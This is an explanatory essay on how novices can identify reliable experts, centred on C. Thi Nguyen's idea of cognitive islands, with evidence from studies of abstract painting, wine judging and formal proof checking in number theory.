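# Cognitive islands: finding reliable experts where outsiders have no test of expertise

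## Why people depend on experts they cannot check

A cognitive island is a field in which a person already needs expertise to tell who the experts are. C. Thi Nguyen coined the term in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, published online in *Synthese* in 2018, and proposed morality, aesthetics and perhaps philosophy itself as likely examples. The idea belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another. The older, more general question behind it is how someone who lacks the knowledge to judge a claim can judge the person who makes it.

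Nguyen describes a complete beginner listening to two climatologists who recommend radically different interventions in the climate. Each cites atmospheric studies and complicated statistics. The beginner lacks the training to evaluate the studies or either climatologist's criticisms of the other's. Watching them argue helps a little, but the one who always has an answer ready may know more or may just be the better debater.

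John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) argues that people rely on experts they cannot check for most of what they believe. Hardwig begins by listing things he believes without having the evidence for them: that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat is a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine looking into any one of these, but he could not look into them all, and some he could not settle however long he tried. Because he struggled with freshman calculus, he thinks he might never be able to obtain the evidence for relativity physics.

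Epistemic dependence is reliance on other people's evidence. In Hardwig's formula, a layperson B has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe a claim p. Hardwig thinks it is rational for B to believe p on this basis, though he admits that B's reasons are strange. They concern A, for instance that A has done the necessary research, and learning them does not strengthen the case for p. If A also relies on someone else, the chain must end with a person who has the evidence for p.

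Someone who insisted on thinking for himself on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, which would be less rational than those of someone who listens to experts. Hardwig therefore calls Kant's view that a responsible person thinks for himself a romantic ideal.

The formula only works if B has good reasons for trusting A, and Hardwig is much less reassuring about that. A layperson can catch the obvious quacks by asking the right questions. But a patient who suspects that her doctor is incompetent would generally have to know what doctors know to settle the matter. She can ask other doctors, but then she is relying on more experts she cannot check. Where the experts are divided and nobody can rank them, Hardwig grants that the layperson must either suspend belief or pick a side on a basis that is not rational. He adds that even the lesser of two experts has a better opinion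 than the layperson's own, but this assumes that the person chosen is an expert and not a fraud.

### Specialists are laypeople too

Hardwig's most striking example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, reporting an experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. William Bugg, one of the physicists, told him that making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups for the analysis, measuring some 300,000 events to isolate 47 of interest. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own paper was produced. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the revisions to theory that the results might require, and most theorists could not have run the experiment.

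These physicists at least worked in one discipline. Elijah Millgram's book *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) is about what happens between disciplines. Nguyen (2018), in *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, reports Millgram's view that knowledge has broken up into specialties with their own jargon and even their own standards for good arguments, so that a well-educated expert in one cannot tell real experts from fake ones in another. Yet practical decisions depend on several specialties at once. A nuclear engineer's design draws on nuclear physics, theoretical physics, materials science and statistics. An argument for a certain kind of reactor shielding may use premises from particle physics and inferences from chemistry to reach a conclusion in engineering, and nobody has mastered every step. Millgram worries particularly about defeaters, which are facts that would undo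 an argument if anyone noticed them. The more fields an argument spans, the less able people are to recognize a defeater.

He also gives the example of a university dean who must approve a new professor. The dean cannot judge candidates outside the dean's own field, and so relies on the department's recommendation. The department's members are often not much better able to judge. Many of them count the candidate's peer-reviewed publications instead of assessing the work, which leaves the decision to specialists in the candidate's subfield.

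Nguyen agrees that specialists in different fields cannot follow each other's reasoning, but he disputes part of what Millgram concludes from this. Millgram calls specialists in other fields "logical aliens" and doubts that a person keeps any intellectual independence when handing a question to someone who reasons by different rules. Nguyen replies that he trusts his accountant precisely because the accountant does not think as he does, since he is bad at accounting. That seems right as far as it goes, because a client who wants correct accounts needs a reliable accountant, and one who reasoned like the client would repeat the client's mistakes. But whether the client should trust the accountant then depends on whether the client can get evidence that the accountant is reliable.

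### The novice and the two experts

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) is the standard treatment of that question. Hardwig had called the layperson's trust "blind", and Alvin Goldman thought the word too strong. A novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have his own reasons to think that one expert is better informed than her rival. Goldman set out to find when this is possible. In his novice/two-expert problem, two people who present themselves as experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in their field, or none that he trusts enough to settle the dispute, and he lacks the time, money or ability to train in it before he must decide. Scientists judging other scientists have an easier task, because they can start from their own views on the subject.

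Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but he can learn from others whether each witness was really at the scene, and he can hear the results of their eye tests. Looking for a similar check on experts such as climatologists, Goldman goes through five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and suggests that the best may be an expert's record of being right.

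To judge an expert by past record, a novice has to know which of the expert's earlier answers were correct, and a novice is by definition someone who does not know the answers. Goldman deals with this by distinguishing esoteric statements from exoteric ones. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, either because he does not understand the vocabulary or because he understands it but has no means of checking. An exoteric statement is one whose truth he can find out for himself. The same statement can be esoteric from one standpoint and exoteric from another, and the standpoint can change. In Goldman's example, ordinary people in the year 2000 could only guess whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130, but anyone standing in a Santa Fe street that day will know.

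Repairs work the same way. When a mechanic says what will fix a broken car, her statement is esoteric for the owner, who doesn't know what would get it running again. Once she makes the repair and the car runs, he can see that she was right. Goldman says the same of air-conditioning systems and sick bodies. He adds that lucky guesses are unlikely to explain such successes, because the questions have so many possible answers. A doctor, for example, has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines. If someone repeatedly gets questions like this right, a novice can infer that she has special knowledge without acquiring any of it himself.

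The owner learns only that the repair worked, though. He still can't tell whether the mechanic correctly explained the fault, because a mechanic with a muddled theory and good habits would pass the same test.

Goldman also concedes that novices can only occasionally obtain an expert's track record. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts*, a later overview, thinks that checking track records works only in certain disciplines. In his view, biology, history, politics, mathematics and philosophy do not make predictions in the relevant sense, and even in predictive sciences, many predictions are confirmed in laboratories, in ways that mean nothing to outsiders. Nguyen, by contrast, objects that Goldman's account leaves out some good tests. When a forecaster says that it will rain tomorrow, nobody can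 verify the statement yet, but everybody can tomorrow, so it is not esoteric.

### What counts as an expert, and what the novice wants to know

Goldman is interested in "cognitive" experts, people who hold a substantial body of true beliefs in a field, far more than most people do, and who can use it to answer new questions. He sets aside experts whose expertise is a skill, such as violinists and billiards players. A person can have a reputation for cognitive expertise without having it.

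Such expertise is harder to define than it seems. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician as a friend. Whenever someone asks Max a mathematical question, he gets the answer from his friend at once. Max would have an excellent record, but Grundmann denies that he is an expert because he cannot reason from mathematical evidence himself. The difference hardly matters to someone who only wants correct answers, as long as the friend keeps answering. But the example shows that a person can have a record of right answers merely by having access to an expert.

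Nguyen wants his account of expertise to include skills as well as true beliefs. If you claim to be an expert axe-thrower, he can test you by handing you an axe and pointing to a target, without asking you to state anything. He includes skills because he is convinced by arguments that being good at morality is more of a skill than a stock of true beliefs. An account that covered only statements would therefore miss one of the fields he most wants to understand. But some skills are hard to test. Anyone can see an axe hit a target, whereas it takes a trained ear to tell an outstanding violinist from a merely good one.

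People who talk of "finding an expert" also tend to conflate two tasks, which Nguyen calls identifying and assessing. Identifying means telling genuine experts from fakes, and assessing means judging how good an expert is, which matters most when genuine experts disagree. A patient who gets conflicting advice from two competent surgeons has to assess them. If one of the advisers never went to medical school, the patient has a problem of identification, and may not know it. Goldman's novice faces both problems at once because, as Goldman notes, the novice doesn't know whether either of the two rivals is an expert at all.

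Evidence that helps a novice choose among real experts may be useless for identifying them. For example, a novice might count how many other climatologists side with each of two who disagree. Nguyen points out that before anyone can make this count, someone must already have sorted the genuine climatologists from the impostors.

### Plato's doctor

The earliest well-known version of the problem is about how to identify who has knowledge. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates questions Critias, who has defined temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge and of its absence. Socrates argues that this science would not let people see who knows what. If it did, he says, it would be enormously useful, because people would do only what they understood and leave the rest to those who understood it, and a household or state run this way would be free from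 error.

He argues that people know about health through medicine and about building through the builder's art. Someone who had only the knowledge of knowledge could tell that a man knows something, but not what he knows. To find out whether a man is truly a doctor, this person would have to examine him on health and disease, checking whether what he says about them is true and whether what he does about them is right. Critias agrees that only another doctor could check either, because both checks require the medical art. He concludes that people can recognize experts only in their own craft, as a craftsman recognizes his "fellow-artist".

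Socrates is attacking a definition here, and he says his conclusion follows if temperance is only a science of science. But the step about the doctor's words and acts can hold without that definition, and it is the step that matters for the modern problem. It is too strong for medicine. An untrained patient can often see that he has recovered, and Goldman counts the mending of a sick body among the repairs that a novice can verify. Recovery is rough evidence, since many people get better on their own, so Goldman has the novice compare treated cases with untreated ones. In the same passage, though, Socrates mentions justice alongside health, as the subject of politics. It is much less clear what an untrained person could look at to see that someone's advice about justice had worked.

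Socrates concedes to Critias that the knowledge of knowledge might make a person better at questioning others about subjects he has learned himself. This does not help the complete novice, but people who know something of a field may be able to judge others in it.

Goldman credits Scott LaBarge with bringing Plato's treatment to his attention. According to Nguyen, LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997) is one of several works arguing that moral experts are hard to find for reasons of this kind. Grundmann also links LaBarge with the proposal that novices can recognize experts by their ability to teach. Grundmann objects that people have successfully taught astrology, phrenology and alchemy, and that their pupils applied what they had learned to new cases and often taught it well themselves. Successful teaching may well be a sign of expertise if it means that pupils gain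 real knowledge, but a novice cannot tell whether they have. A novice can easily see whether pupils have gained what passes for knowledge, but alchemists can teach that too.

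## The two conditions that make a field a cognitive island

Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island when it meets two conditions. It is subtle, meaning that it has no test of expertise whose result an outsider can interpret. It is also isolated, meaning that no field with such a test depends on its results. A field that meets only one of these conditions is still on what he calls the cognitive mainland, where novices can identify and assess experts without any expertise of their own.

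### Tests of a person and tests of a profession

Some tests of expertise work on one person at a time, such as having an axe-thrower throw at a target. Aeronautical engineering has no test as quick. Nguyen can barely understand what an aeronautical engineer says about airplanes, so he cannot assess any of her individual statements. But he can see that planes rarely crash, which gives him reason to trust the profession as a whole, and therefore its internal standards. He can then treat a particular engineer's license from the professional association and her peer-reviewed research as evidence of her expertise.

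The planes suggest that the profession keeps most incompetent designers away from planes, or catches their mistakes in time, but they don't show which of two licensed engineers is right about a new wing. So a test of a whole profession helps a novice much more with identifying experts than with assessing them.

Nguyen calls both of these fields obvious because each produces some results that an outsider can recognize as successful. How easily an outsider can do this varies. Nguyen might need some algebra to check his accountant's work, for example, which many but not all adults know. For simplicity, he counts a field as obvious when the average adult can interpret its tests.

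In a subtle field, it takes considerable expertise to tell good results from bad. Nguyen suggests abstract expressionist painting, number theory and particle physics as candidates. To him, a good proof in number theory looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. An outsider who needs advice may fall for an individual fraud, such as a fake guru, or wonder whether the whole field is a fraud, as people have said of new age healing, Freudian psychology and modern art. Even if the outsider finds the legitimate experts, they may disagree. Looking like nonsense from outside is also weak evidence that a field is nonsense, because a genuine but subtle field would look that way too.

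Outsiders can sometimes spot a bad field more easily than they can confirm a good one. In his companion paper on intellectual autonomy, Nguyen follows Millgram in noting that whole fields have lost credibility when their top journals published deliberate gibberish. Outsiders can understand this failure once the hoaxer admits to it. He also cites Daphne Miller's point that anyone can see how often nutrition scientists condemn their field's own recent advice. But neither test can show that a field is sound. A journal that has never published a hoax may never have received one, and a field that never reverses itself may never check its claims. Reversals don't prove that a field is bad either, since a field that corrects its errors has to reverse itself sometimes.

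Millgram thinks that every academic discipline is at least subtle, because a person has to belong to a discipline to apply its standards. This argument shows that outsiders can't check an expert's reasoning, but a field is subtle in Nguyen's sense only if they can't check its results either. Airplane passengers can check the results of aeronautical engineering without applying its standards, by seeing whether the plane arrives.

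### Borrowing a test from another field

Nguyen classes particle physics as subtle, but he trusts it because nuclear engineers rely on it. Nuclear engineering has obvious tests, since reactors run and bombs explode. Working reactors give him reason to trust the engineers, and the engineers trust the physicists. Trust in the field then gives him some reason to trust its licenses and the way it ranks its own members.

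Nguyen takes this method's name, "indirect calibration", from Philip Kitcher's *The Advancement of Science* (1993). As Goldman explains, Kitcher was describing how scientists rate their colleagues. In direct calibration, a scientist judges a colleague by her own opinions. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists she has already judged directly. Both methods start from what she believes about the subject, so a novice cannot use them. A novice can use Nguyen's version because it starts from a working reactor.

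The same chain can also give an outsider reason to distrust a field. In the companion paper, Nguyen invents a field called theoretical Jungian macroeconomics, with its own university departments and specialty journal. An outsider who trusts it cannot judge any of its claims, but he has a reason to stop trusting it if he notices that all the fields that draw on it are starting to fail their tests.

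Nguyen uses indirect calibration to answer Millgram's worry about arguments that run through many specialties. Those arguments end in practical results, such as a design for reactor shielding, so the specialties that worry Millgram most are connected to something outsiders can test.

Free jazz seems to have no such connection. Outsiders cannot hear which performances are brilliant, so they can easily accuse the whole field of fraud. Nguyen cannot think of any field outside the arts that depends on the judgments of jazz critics. He says much the same of morality, though whether morality has a test is a separate dispute.

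The table classifies four of Nguyen's examples. He does not say what depends on axe-throwing or aeronautical engineering, but a field with its own test is not a cognitive island, regardless of what depends on it.

| Field | Is there a test that outsiders can read? | Does a testable field depend on it? | Cognitive island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axe-throwing | Yes, for each person: the axe hits the target | Apparently not | No |
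| Aeronautical engineering | Yes, for the profession: planes stay up | Yes, for example commercial aviation | No |
| Particle physics | No | Yes, nuclear engineering | No |
| Free jazz | No | Apparently not | Probably |

Nguyen slightly overstates the problem in concluding that novices on an island are "cognitively helpless" because they cannot judge an expert's track record. Track records are only one of the five kinds of evidence on Goldman's list, which also includes evidence about an expert's interests and biases. A novice who knows nothing about a field can still find out that an adviser earns a commission on what he recommends, and so has reason to be wary of him. But finding out that an adviser earns no commission would not tell the novice whether he knows anything.

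### Degrees, observers and dates

Both conditions are matters of degree. Tests vary in how easy they are to read, and the chain from a subject to a testable field varies in length. If a subject connects to a test only through four other fields, an outsider has to believe that each of them relies on the one before it.

A field might also be an island for one person and not for another. A nuclear engineer can find out at work whether the physicists' figures are any good, but someone who has never heard that engineers use particle physics can't use that link to judge the physicists. A field might also stop being an island when somebody builds a machine that depends on it. Before anyone had built a reactor or a nuclear bomb, no outsider could have used either as evidence of the physicists' expertise.

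Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive swamp" if it is not a perfect island but works very much like one for a while because its tests and links are so difficult and obscure. His example is high-end finance. Millgram had asked what could explain the crash after the mortgage bubble better than the difficulty outsiders have in checking that field. Finance does have a test that outsiders can use, since anybody can understand that a bank has collapsed. During the boom, however, the collapses had not yet happened, so outsiders were little better off than if there had been no test.

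A swamp may be worse than an island in one respect, because outsiders may not realize that they can't identify the experts. A novice listening to free jazz probably knows that he can't tell who is good. But an investor who sees several years of steady profits may think that they are a test of skill, when the risks taken to earn them just haven't led to losses yet.

### How much a link can support

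The weak point in the chain from reactors to physicists is the step from the physics that engineers use to physics as a whole. A reactor will not work unless its designers know how nuclei split and how neutrons behave, but it could run safely for decades even if more speculative physics, such as a theory about an undetected particle, were badly wrong. Similarly, when Nguyen extends his trust from engineers to mathematicians, a bridge that stands up is evidence only for the mathematics used to design it.

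A working reactor might still be some evidence that the rest of physics is reliable. If the same departments train nuclear physicists and those who work on untested theories, and the same journals review their work, then success in one area is some evidence of good standards in the other. But this evidence is weak if the success didn't depend on good standards alone. Experiments also exposed mistakes about neutrons, and they can't do this for a theory that nobody yet knows how to test.

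A result can be useful even if the theory behind it is false. The caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, made successful predictions before physicists abandoned it. An outsider who knows that engineers successfully use a field's results has good reason to trust those results, but less reason to trust the field's explanation of them.

The testable field must also actually depend on the other field, which means it does worse when the other field's results are wrong. Suppose a shipping company consults an astrologer before every voyage, and its ships nearly always arrive. Anyone can check that the ships arrive, but their arrival is no evidence for astrology if they would have arrived anyway. Outsiders can easily find out whether one field consults another, but finding out whether the consultation makes a difference is much harder.

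In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Neil Levy (2024) argues that knowing how much weight to put on findings from other fields takes expertise in one's own. An outsider can easily learn that neuroscientists should defer to the physicists who refine brain scanners. But if Levy is right, a novice may know that nuclear engineers use particle physics without knowing how much of it they use, or how serious the consequences would be if it were wrong.

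Levy concludes more generally that novices' methods for choosing experts only extend trust they already have to new people and new claims, so they work well only for someone who already trusts the right sources. Indirect calibration does extend trust from engineers to physicists. But in Nguyen's example, the trust in engineers is based on a reactor that works, which is better than happening to trust the right people. How much better depends on how the novice knows about the reactor, and most people know about reactors from other people's reports.

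### When visible records fail to reveal experts

Nguyen's two conditions concern whether a novice can access an expert's record. Access would help little if the record didn't show who the experts are. In *Track Records*, Alice Huang tests whether records do show this, using a computer simulation of a scientific community in which everyone can see everyone else's full record and nobody misreads it.

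The simulated scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads. They consider six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises her beliefs, which imply a forecast for the next toss. The forecast's score is 1 minus the square of its error. For example, a forecast of 30% heads scores 1 − (0.3 − 1)² = 0.51 if the coin lands heads, and 1 − (0.3 − 0)² = 0.91 if it lands tails. A scientist's track record is the average of her scores so far.

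Each scientist combines her own evidence with what others believe. Her confidence in a hypothesis H is

P(H) = c × P_evidence(H) + (1 − c) × P_testimony(H).

The first part comes from her own tosses, with random errors that are larger for some scientists than for others. The second part is the average confidence of her informants in the previous round. She picks her informants from the top of the track-record ranking. The most demanding scientists listen only to the top 5%, and the least demanding listen to the top half. The weight she gives her own evidence, c, also varies between scientists. Informants report only their conclusions, so she can't see the tosses behind them.

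Huang measured how accurate the scientists' beliefs about the coin were and how well that accuracy matched their standing, meaning how much others sought their testimony. She calls a community's ability to recognize its own experts "meta-expertise". If a community had it, outsiders could trust the most respected scientists.

In the baseline version, c is 1 for everyone. The scientists rank one another but don't change their beliefs in response. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 600 runs, standing soon came to match accuracy, as one would expect. When the scientists also learned from the colleagues they ranked highest, their beliefs were less accurate on average than if they had ignored one another, and standing was a much poorer guide to who was right.

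Part of the explanation is that after a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance. The others start listening to them, and the lucky scientists' mistakes spread. Huang found that the damage lasts even after the records are long enough to be informative, because by then everyone believes nearly the same thing. In her example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and two scientists estimate 70% and 72%. On average their scores would differ by only 0.0004 per toss, while the luck of a single toss can change a score by 0.4, so it would take many thousands of tosses to tell the two scientists apart reliably.

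Huang acknowledges that who is best matters less when everyone is almost equally good. The lower accuracy is more serious, because it means the community as a whole did worse by paying attention to its best performers.

To check her explanation, she changed one thing at a time. In one version, the scientists listened to no one until round 51. Accuracy then improved greatly. Standing matched accuracy as closely as in the baseline, but the match weakened again as opinions converged. In another version, half the scientists chose their informants at random. This kept opinions more varied and helped with both problems, but accuracy rose much less because some scientists were listening to poor forecasters.

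Neither remedy is easy to apply outside a simulation. Experiments are expensive, and many questions don't produce a long series of predictions. Choosing informants at random helps the community, but each scientist does better for herself by listening to those with good records, so she has little personal reason to choose at random.

The result also depends on how people learn whom to trust. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman (2022), simulated inquirers gradually formed networks in which the unreliable ones consulted the reliable ones. Huang attributes the difference to several features of that model. Its inquirers learn slowly, so they explore for a long time before settling on anyone. They see only the results of the people they consulted, and they can change how many people they consult. She thinks real scientists' freedom to change that number probably falls somewhere between the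 two models.

Huang's model covers scientists who have their own evidence. It includes no complete novices, and she sets aside art experts and film critics, so it does not show that a car owner is wrong to judge a mechanic by the repairs. It is more relevant to Nguyen's discussion of aeronautical engineers and particle physicists, where the outsider moves from trusting a field to trusting how it ranks its members. The field's success may justify the first kind of trust but not the second, because a field can do well as a whole while its most famous members owe some of their standing to early luck.

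A visible record is most useful when it is long and the people being compared have formed their opinions separately. Even then it can mislead. Huang mentions, but does not model, a top scientist who works only on extremely difficult questions and so has a worse record than less able colleagues.

### An idealization

On Nguyen's definition, a field is not a perfect island if it has even one test that outsiders can read, or one useful link to a testable field. That makes perfect islands hard to find. Nguyen says they may be rare or may not exist, though he suspects they do, and he does not argue at length that any particular field is one. He wants to know what would happen to people who need experts in such a field, whichever fields those turn out to be.

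He thinks the idea would be useful even if no field fitted it perfectly, because some fields are more isolated than others, and studying the extreme case is a way to start thinking about the milder ones. In practice, anyone who needs advice needs to know how good the available tests and links are, and whether they will give a result in time for the decision.

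## Evidence on the proposed examples: art, wine, mathematics, finance and philosophy

Two of Nguyen's examples come from common claims that novices cannot tell an abstract expressionist painting from a child's and that the average drinker cannot tell fine wine from cheap. He does not check either claim, but psychologists and economists have run experiments that bear on both. His other examples include number theory, high-end finance and philosophy.

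### Abstract painting

In 2007 an art critic offered her two-year-old son's ketchup paintings on the Saatchi Online Gallery as a joke, with a description that likened them to Jackson Pollock's work. Some sold, and the boy, Freddie Linsky, was invited to exhibit. The psychologist Ellen Winner tells the story in *Could Your Child Really Paint That?* (2018), which describes her laboratory's experiments on whether untrained people can tell a child's paintings from an artist's.

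In the earliest of these studies, *Seeing the Mind Behind the Art* (2011), Hawley-Dolan and Winner showed students pairs of paintings and asked which they liked more and which was the better work. There were 32 art students and 40 psychology students (National Geographic, *A child couldn’t paint that*) and 30 pairs of paintings (Behavioral Scientist, *You Can’t Ape It*). One painting in each pair was by a well-known abstract expressionist, such as Mark Rothko or Hans Hofmann. The other was by a child, an ape, a monkey or an elephant, and resembled it in color, line, brushstroke and medium. Some pairs had no labels, some had correct labels, and some had the labels swapped.

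According to Winner, participants chose the artist's painting as the better work 65% of the time without labels, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose it 79% of the time with correct labels and 62% with swapped ones. Correct labels thus raised the figure by 14 points, but swapped labels lowered it by only 3, so people mostly kept to what they saw when the label contradicted it.

*Your kid could not have done that* (Snapper, Oranç and colleagues, 2015) used the same pairs but asked people directly which painting was the artist's, since choosing the better painting is a slightly different task. The average score was 63%, and the result was the same when the paintings were shown one at a time. Winner's group also had other viewers rate single paintings on six qualities, without mentioning who had made them. The artists' work scored higher only on how intentional it seemed and how much visual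 structure it had.

Winner concludes that people are wrong to claim their child could have made an abstract expressionist painting. That is fair as a claim about the paintings, because people could not beat chance unless there was a visible difference. But she also points out that viewers still confused the two kinds of painting about a third of the time, which would make a single judgment a poor basis for choosing a teacher or buying a picture.

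However, a body of work should be easier to judge than a single painting, because many weak judgments can add up to a strong one. Suppose a novice sees 25 pairs of paintings, each with one by Smith and one by Jones, and knows that either Smith or Jones is an acclaimed artist and the other is a child. If the novice has a 63% chance of being right about each pair, and the mistakes are independent, going with the majority of the 25 judgments will identify the artist about 91% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since whatever misleads a novice about one of Smith's paintings is likely to mislead the novice about the next.

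The viewers may have been detecting artistic skill, or only the difference between an adult with a plan and a child or animal without one. *Traces of Intentionality* (Straffon, Perea-García and colleagues, 2025) separated these possibilities by using human paintings from adults with no training in visual art, who had two minutes for each painting and instructions not to depict anything. The other paintings came from captive chimpanzees. From 92 paintings, the researchers picked the ten human and ten chimpanzee works that matched most closely in brightness, number of colors and a statistical measure of visual complexity.

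The humans had used water-based paint and the chimpanzees oil, so viewers might have noticed the paint instead of the composition. The researchers therefore showed some participants altered versions with a common palette and a slight blur. The 68 participants, recruited online, judged whether each painting was by a human or an ape, and they could tell the difference. In a separate study, participants saw more balance, organization and intention in the human paintings, and preferred the paintings that seemed more intentional.

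This weakens the case that the earlier results test artistic expertise. If two minutes of work by an untrained adult also looks intentional, a novice who relies on that impression can rule out the chimpanzee but may accept any adult who paints. Novices in these experiments never had to distinguish an outstanding abstract painter from a mediocre one, or a good critic from a bad one, which are the judgments people usually want advice on.

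Abstract painting is therefore not perfectly subtle, because outsiders can, to some extent, tell professional work from the most incompetent kinds. The evidence does not refute Nguyen's claim about comparisons between serious painters. Abstract painting also still seems to meet the isolation condition for being an island. Other people, including dealers and auction houses, do depend on art critics, and anyone can read an auction price. But a high price shows that buyers agree with the critics, and they might agree just because the critics taught them what to admire.

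### Wine

The evidence on wine drinkers is closer to what Nguyen reports. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better* (Goldstein 2008) analyzed 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings and found that people who did not know the price did not, on average, enjoy expensive wine more. People without wine training enjoyed it slightly less, but experts did not.

Despite these results, ordinary drinkers may have been able to tell the wines apart, since someone can taste a difference and prefer the cheaper wine. The more expensive wine is also not necessarily better. Experts may differ from everyone else because training reveals merits that novices miss, or because it teaches people to like the style of wine that happens to be expensive. A novice cannot tell which is true, which is roughly what one would expect if wine were a subtle field.

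Robert Hodgson tested whether wine judges would give the same wine about the same score three times, not whether they agreed with one another. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) used data from four years of one competition, with 65 to 70 judges tested each year. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle.

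Only about 10% of the judges scored the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave wine from the same bottle scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked.

An outsider who knows nothing about wine can use this method by pouring the glasses and comparing the scores. If a judge gives a bronze to one glass and a gold to another from the same bottle, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, whatever the right verdict is.

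Repeated samples can expose unreliable judges, but they don't show that the remaining judges are right. A judge who gave every dark red wine a gold and every pale one nothing would be perfectly consistent.

The conditions were also demanding. Tasting 30 wines in a row tires the palate, and a wine may taste different after a sweet one than after a dry one. A judge who fails in these conditions might do better with fewer wines and more time. The results count most directly against the reliability of medals, which judges award under these same conditions.

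Experience does not seem to solve the problem. In *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, Hodgson and Cao (2014) built a formal test on the same principle and calculated how likely a judge would be to pass by luck at each level of strictness. When they applied the test to results from a major competition, few judges passed, and many who failed had extensive professional experience. A novice who chose a wine adviser by length of career could easily choose a judge who had failed.

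Hodgson (2009) then tested whether competitions agree with one another, using results for more than 4,000 wines entered in 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one gold medal, but 84% of those gold medalists also received no award in another competition. Winning gold at one competition did not make a wine more likely to win gold at another, and Hodgson concluded that chance greatly influences which wines win.

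Luck could produce so many gold medals. If every competition gave gold to 15% of its entries at random, a wine entered in four of them would miss gold every time with probability 0.85⁴, or about 52%, so it would have a 48% chance of winning at least one. A producer who enters an ordinary wine in enough competitions can expect a gold medal, and shoppers see the medal on the bottle but not the failed entries.

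Some of the disagreement might reflect differences in the rules. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, compare five of the largest international competitions and find that the share of entries winning a medal ranges from 30% to 83%. A wine with 90 points receives silver at the Decanter World Wine Awards and gold at Mundus Vini. They argue that medals could mislead buyers even if every judge could discriminate perfectly between wines and all the judges agreed.

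Different thresholds cannot explain all of Hodgson's results, though. If judges agreed about quality and competitions differed only in strictness, a wine that won gold at a strict competition would be especially likely to win gold at a lenient one, but Hodgson found no such connection. Still, different judges' scores for the same wines tend to be somewhat positively correlated, so they are not pure noise.

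Outsiders can also test some of a wine taster's skills. They can cover the label, ask the taster to name the grape or the region, and then check the answer. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who tasted wine from a large barrel. One noticed a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and the company laughed at both until somebody emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather strap. Everyone present could then see that the two men had noticed something real, but not whether they were right to call the wine good.

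Wine is not a subtle field in the strict sense, because outsiders can test some of a taster's abilities and can catch inconsistent judges without knowing anything about wine. Judgments of quality are much harder to test. They are also largely isolated, because medals themselves help to sell wine, so good sales don't show that a medal was deserved. De Nicolò and Dubois cite research that found a 13% price premium for medal winners in French competitions, but buyers might pay that premium even if the medals were awarded by lottery.

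### Number theory

Nguyen cannot tell a good proof from mechanically generated garbage, but computers can now do part of this. Lean is a programming language in which people can write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules and from what has already been established, regardless of the author's reputation or how persuasive the writing is.

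Writing a proof in this form is called formalization, and it often takes far longer than writing it for human readers. In 2020 the number theorist Peter Scholze asked for help formalizing a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He had already won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, but he was not fully certain of the argument and wanted a check that did not depend on anyone's confidence in him. Volunteers led by Johan Commelin finished the work in Lean in 2022.

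Lean's kernel checks the proof of a statement as typed, which may not be the statement mathematicians care about. For example, Lean will accept a proof of any claim about all numbers greater than five and less than three, because the claim is true when no such numbers exist. Real errors of this kind are harder to spot, since contradictory assumptions can be buried in a long list of conditions. A formula copied from a textbook may also mean something different in Lean because of Lean's conventions. In the natural numbers, for instance, Lean subtracts 3 from 2 and gets 0.

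Someone who understands both Lean and the mathematics must therefore read the final statement and the definitions it uses. This is much less work than checking the whole proof, which may run to hundreds of pages even when its conclusion fits in a few lines. Outsiders still have to trust that expert, but Lean can reduce what the expert has to get right.

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows why this matters. The conjecture concerns sums a + b = c, where a, b and c are positive whole numbers with no common factor greater than 1. It compares c with r, the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c, but for 5 + 27 = 32 the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so r is only 30. The conjecture is that for any positive number ε, however small, only finitely many such sums have c greater than r raised to the power 1 + ε.

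In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, that claimed to prove the abc conjecture. They used a theory he had largely built himself, and few number theorists could follow them. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and then argued, in *Why abc is still a conjecture*, that the proof had a serious gap at a step called Corollary 3.12. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating objects as identical when it has to keep them separate. He was chief editor of a journal published by his own institute, which accepted the papers after he had withdrawn from the review and printed them in 2021. Many number theorists remained unconvinced.

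An outsider here faces two groups of professionals, each of which thinks the other has failed to understand. Degrees, prizes and peer review don't help the outsider choose between them, since both sides have them. Even most number theorists could not judge the dispute without first spending months or years learning a theory that might turn out not to work.

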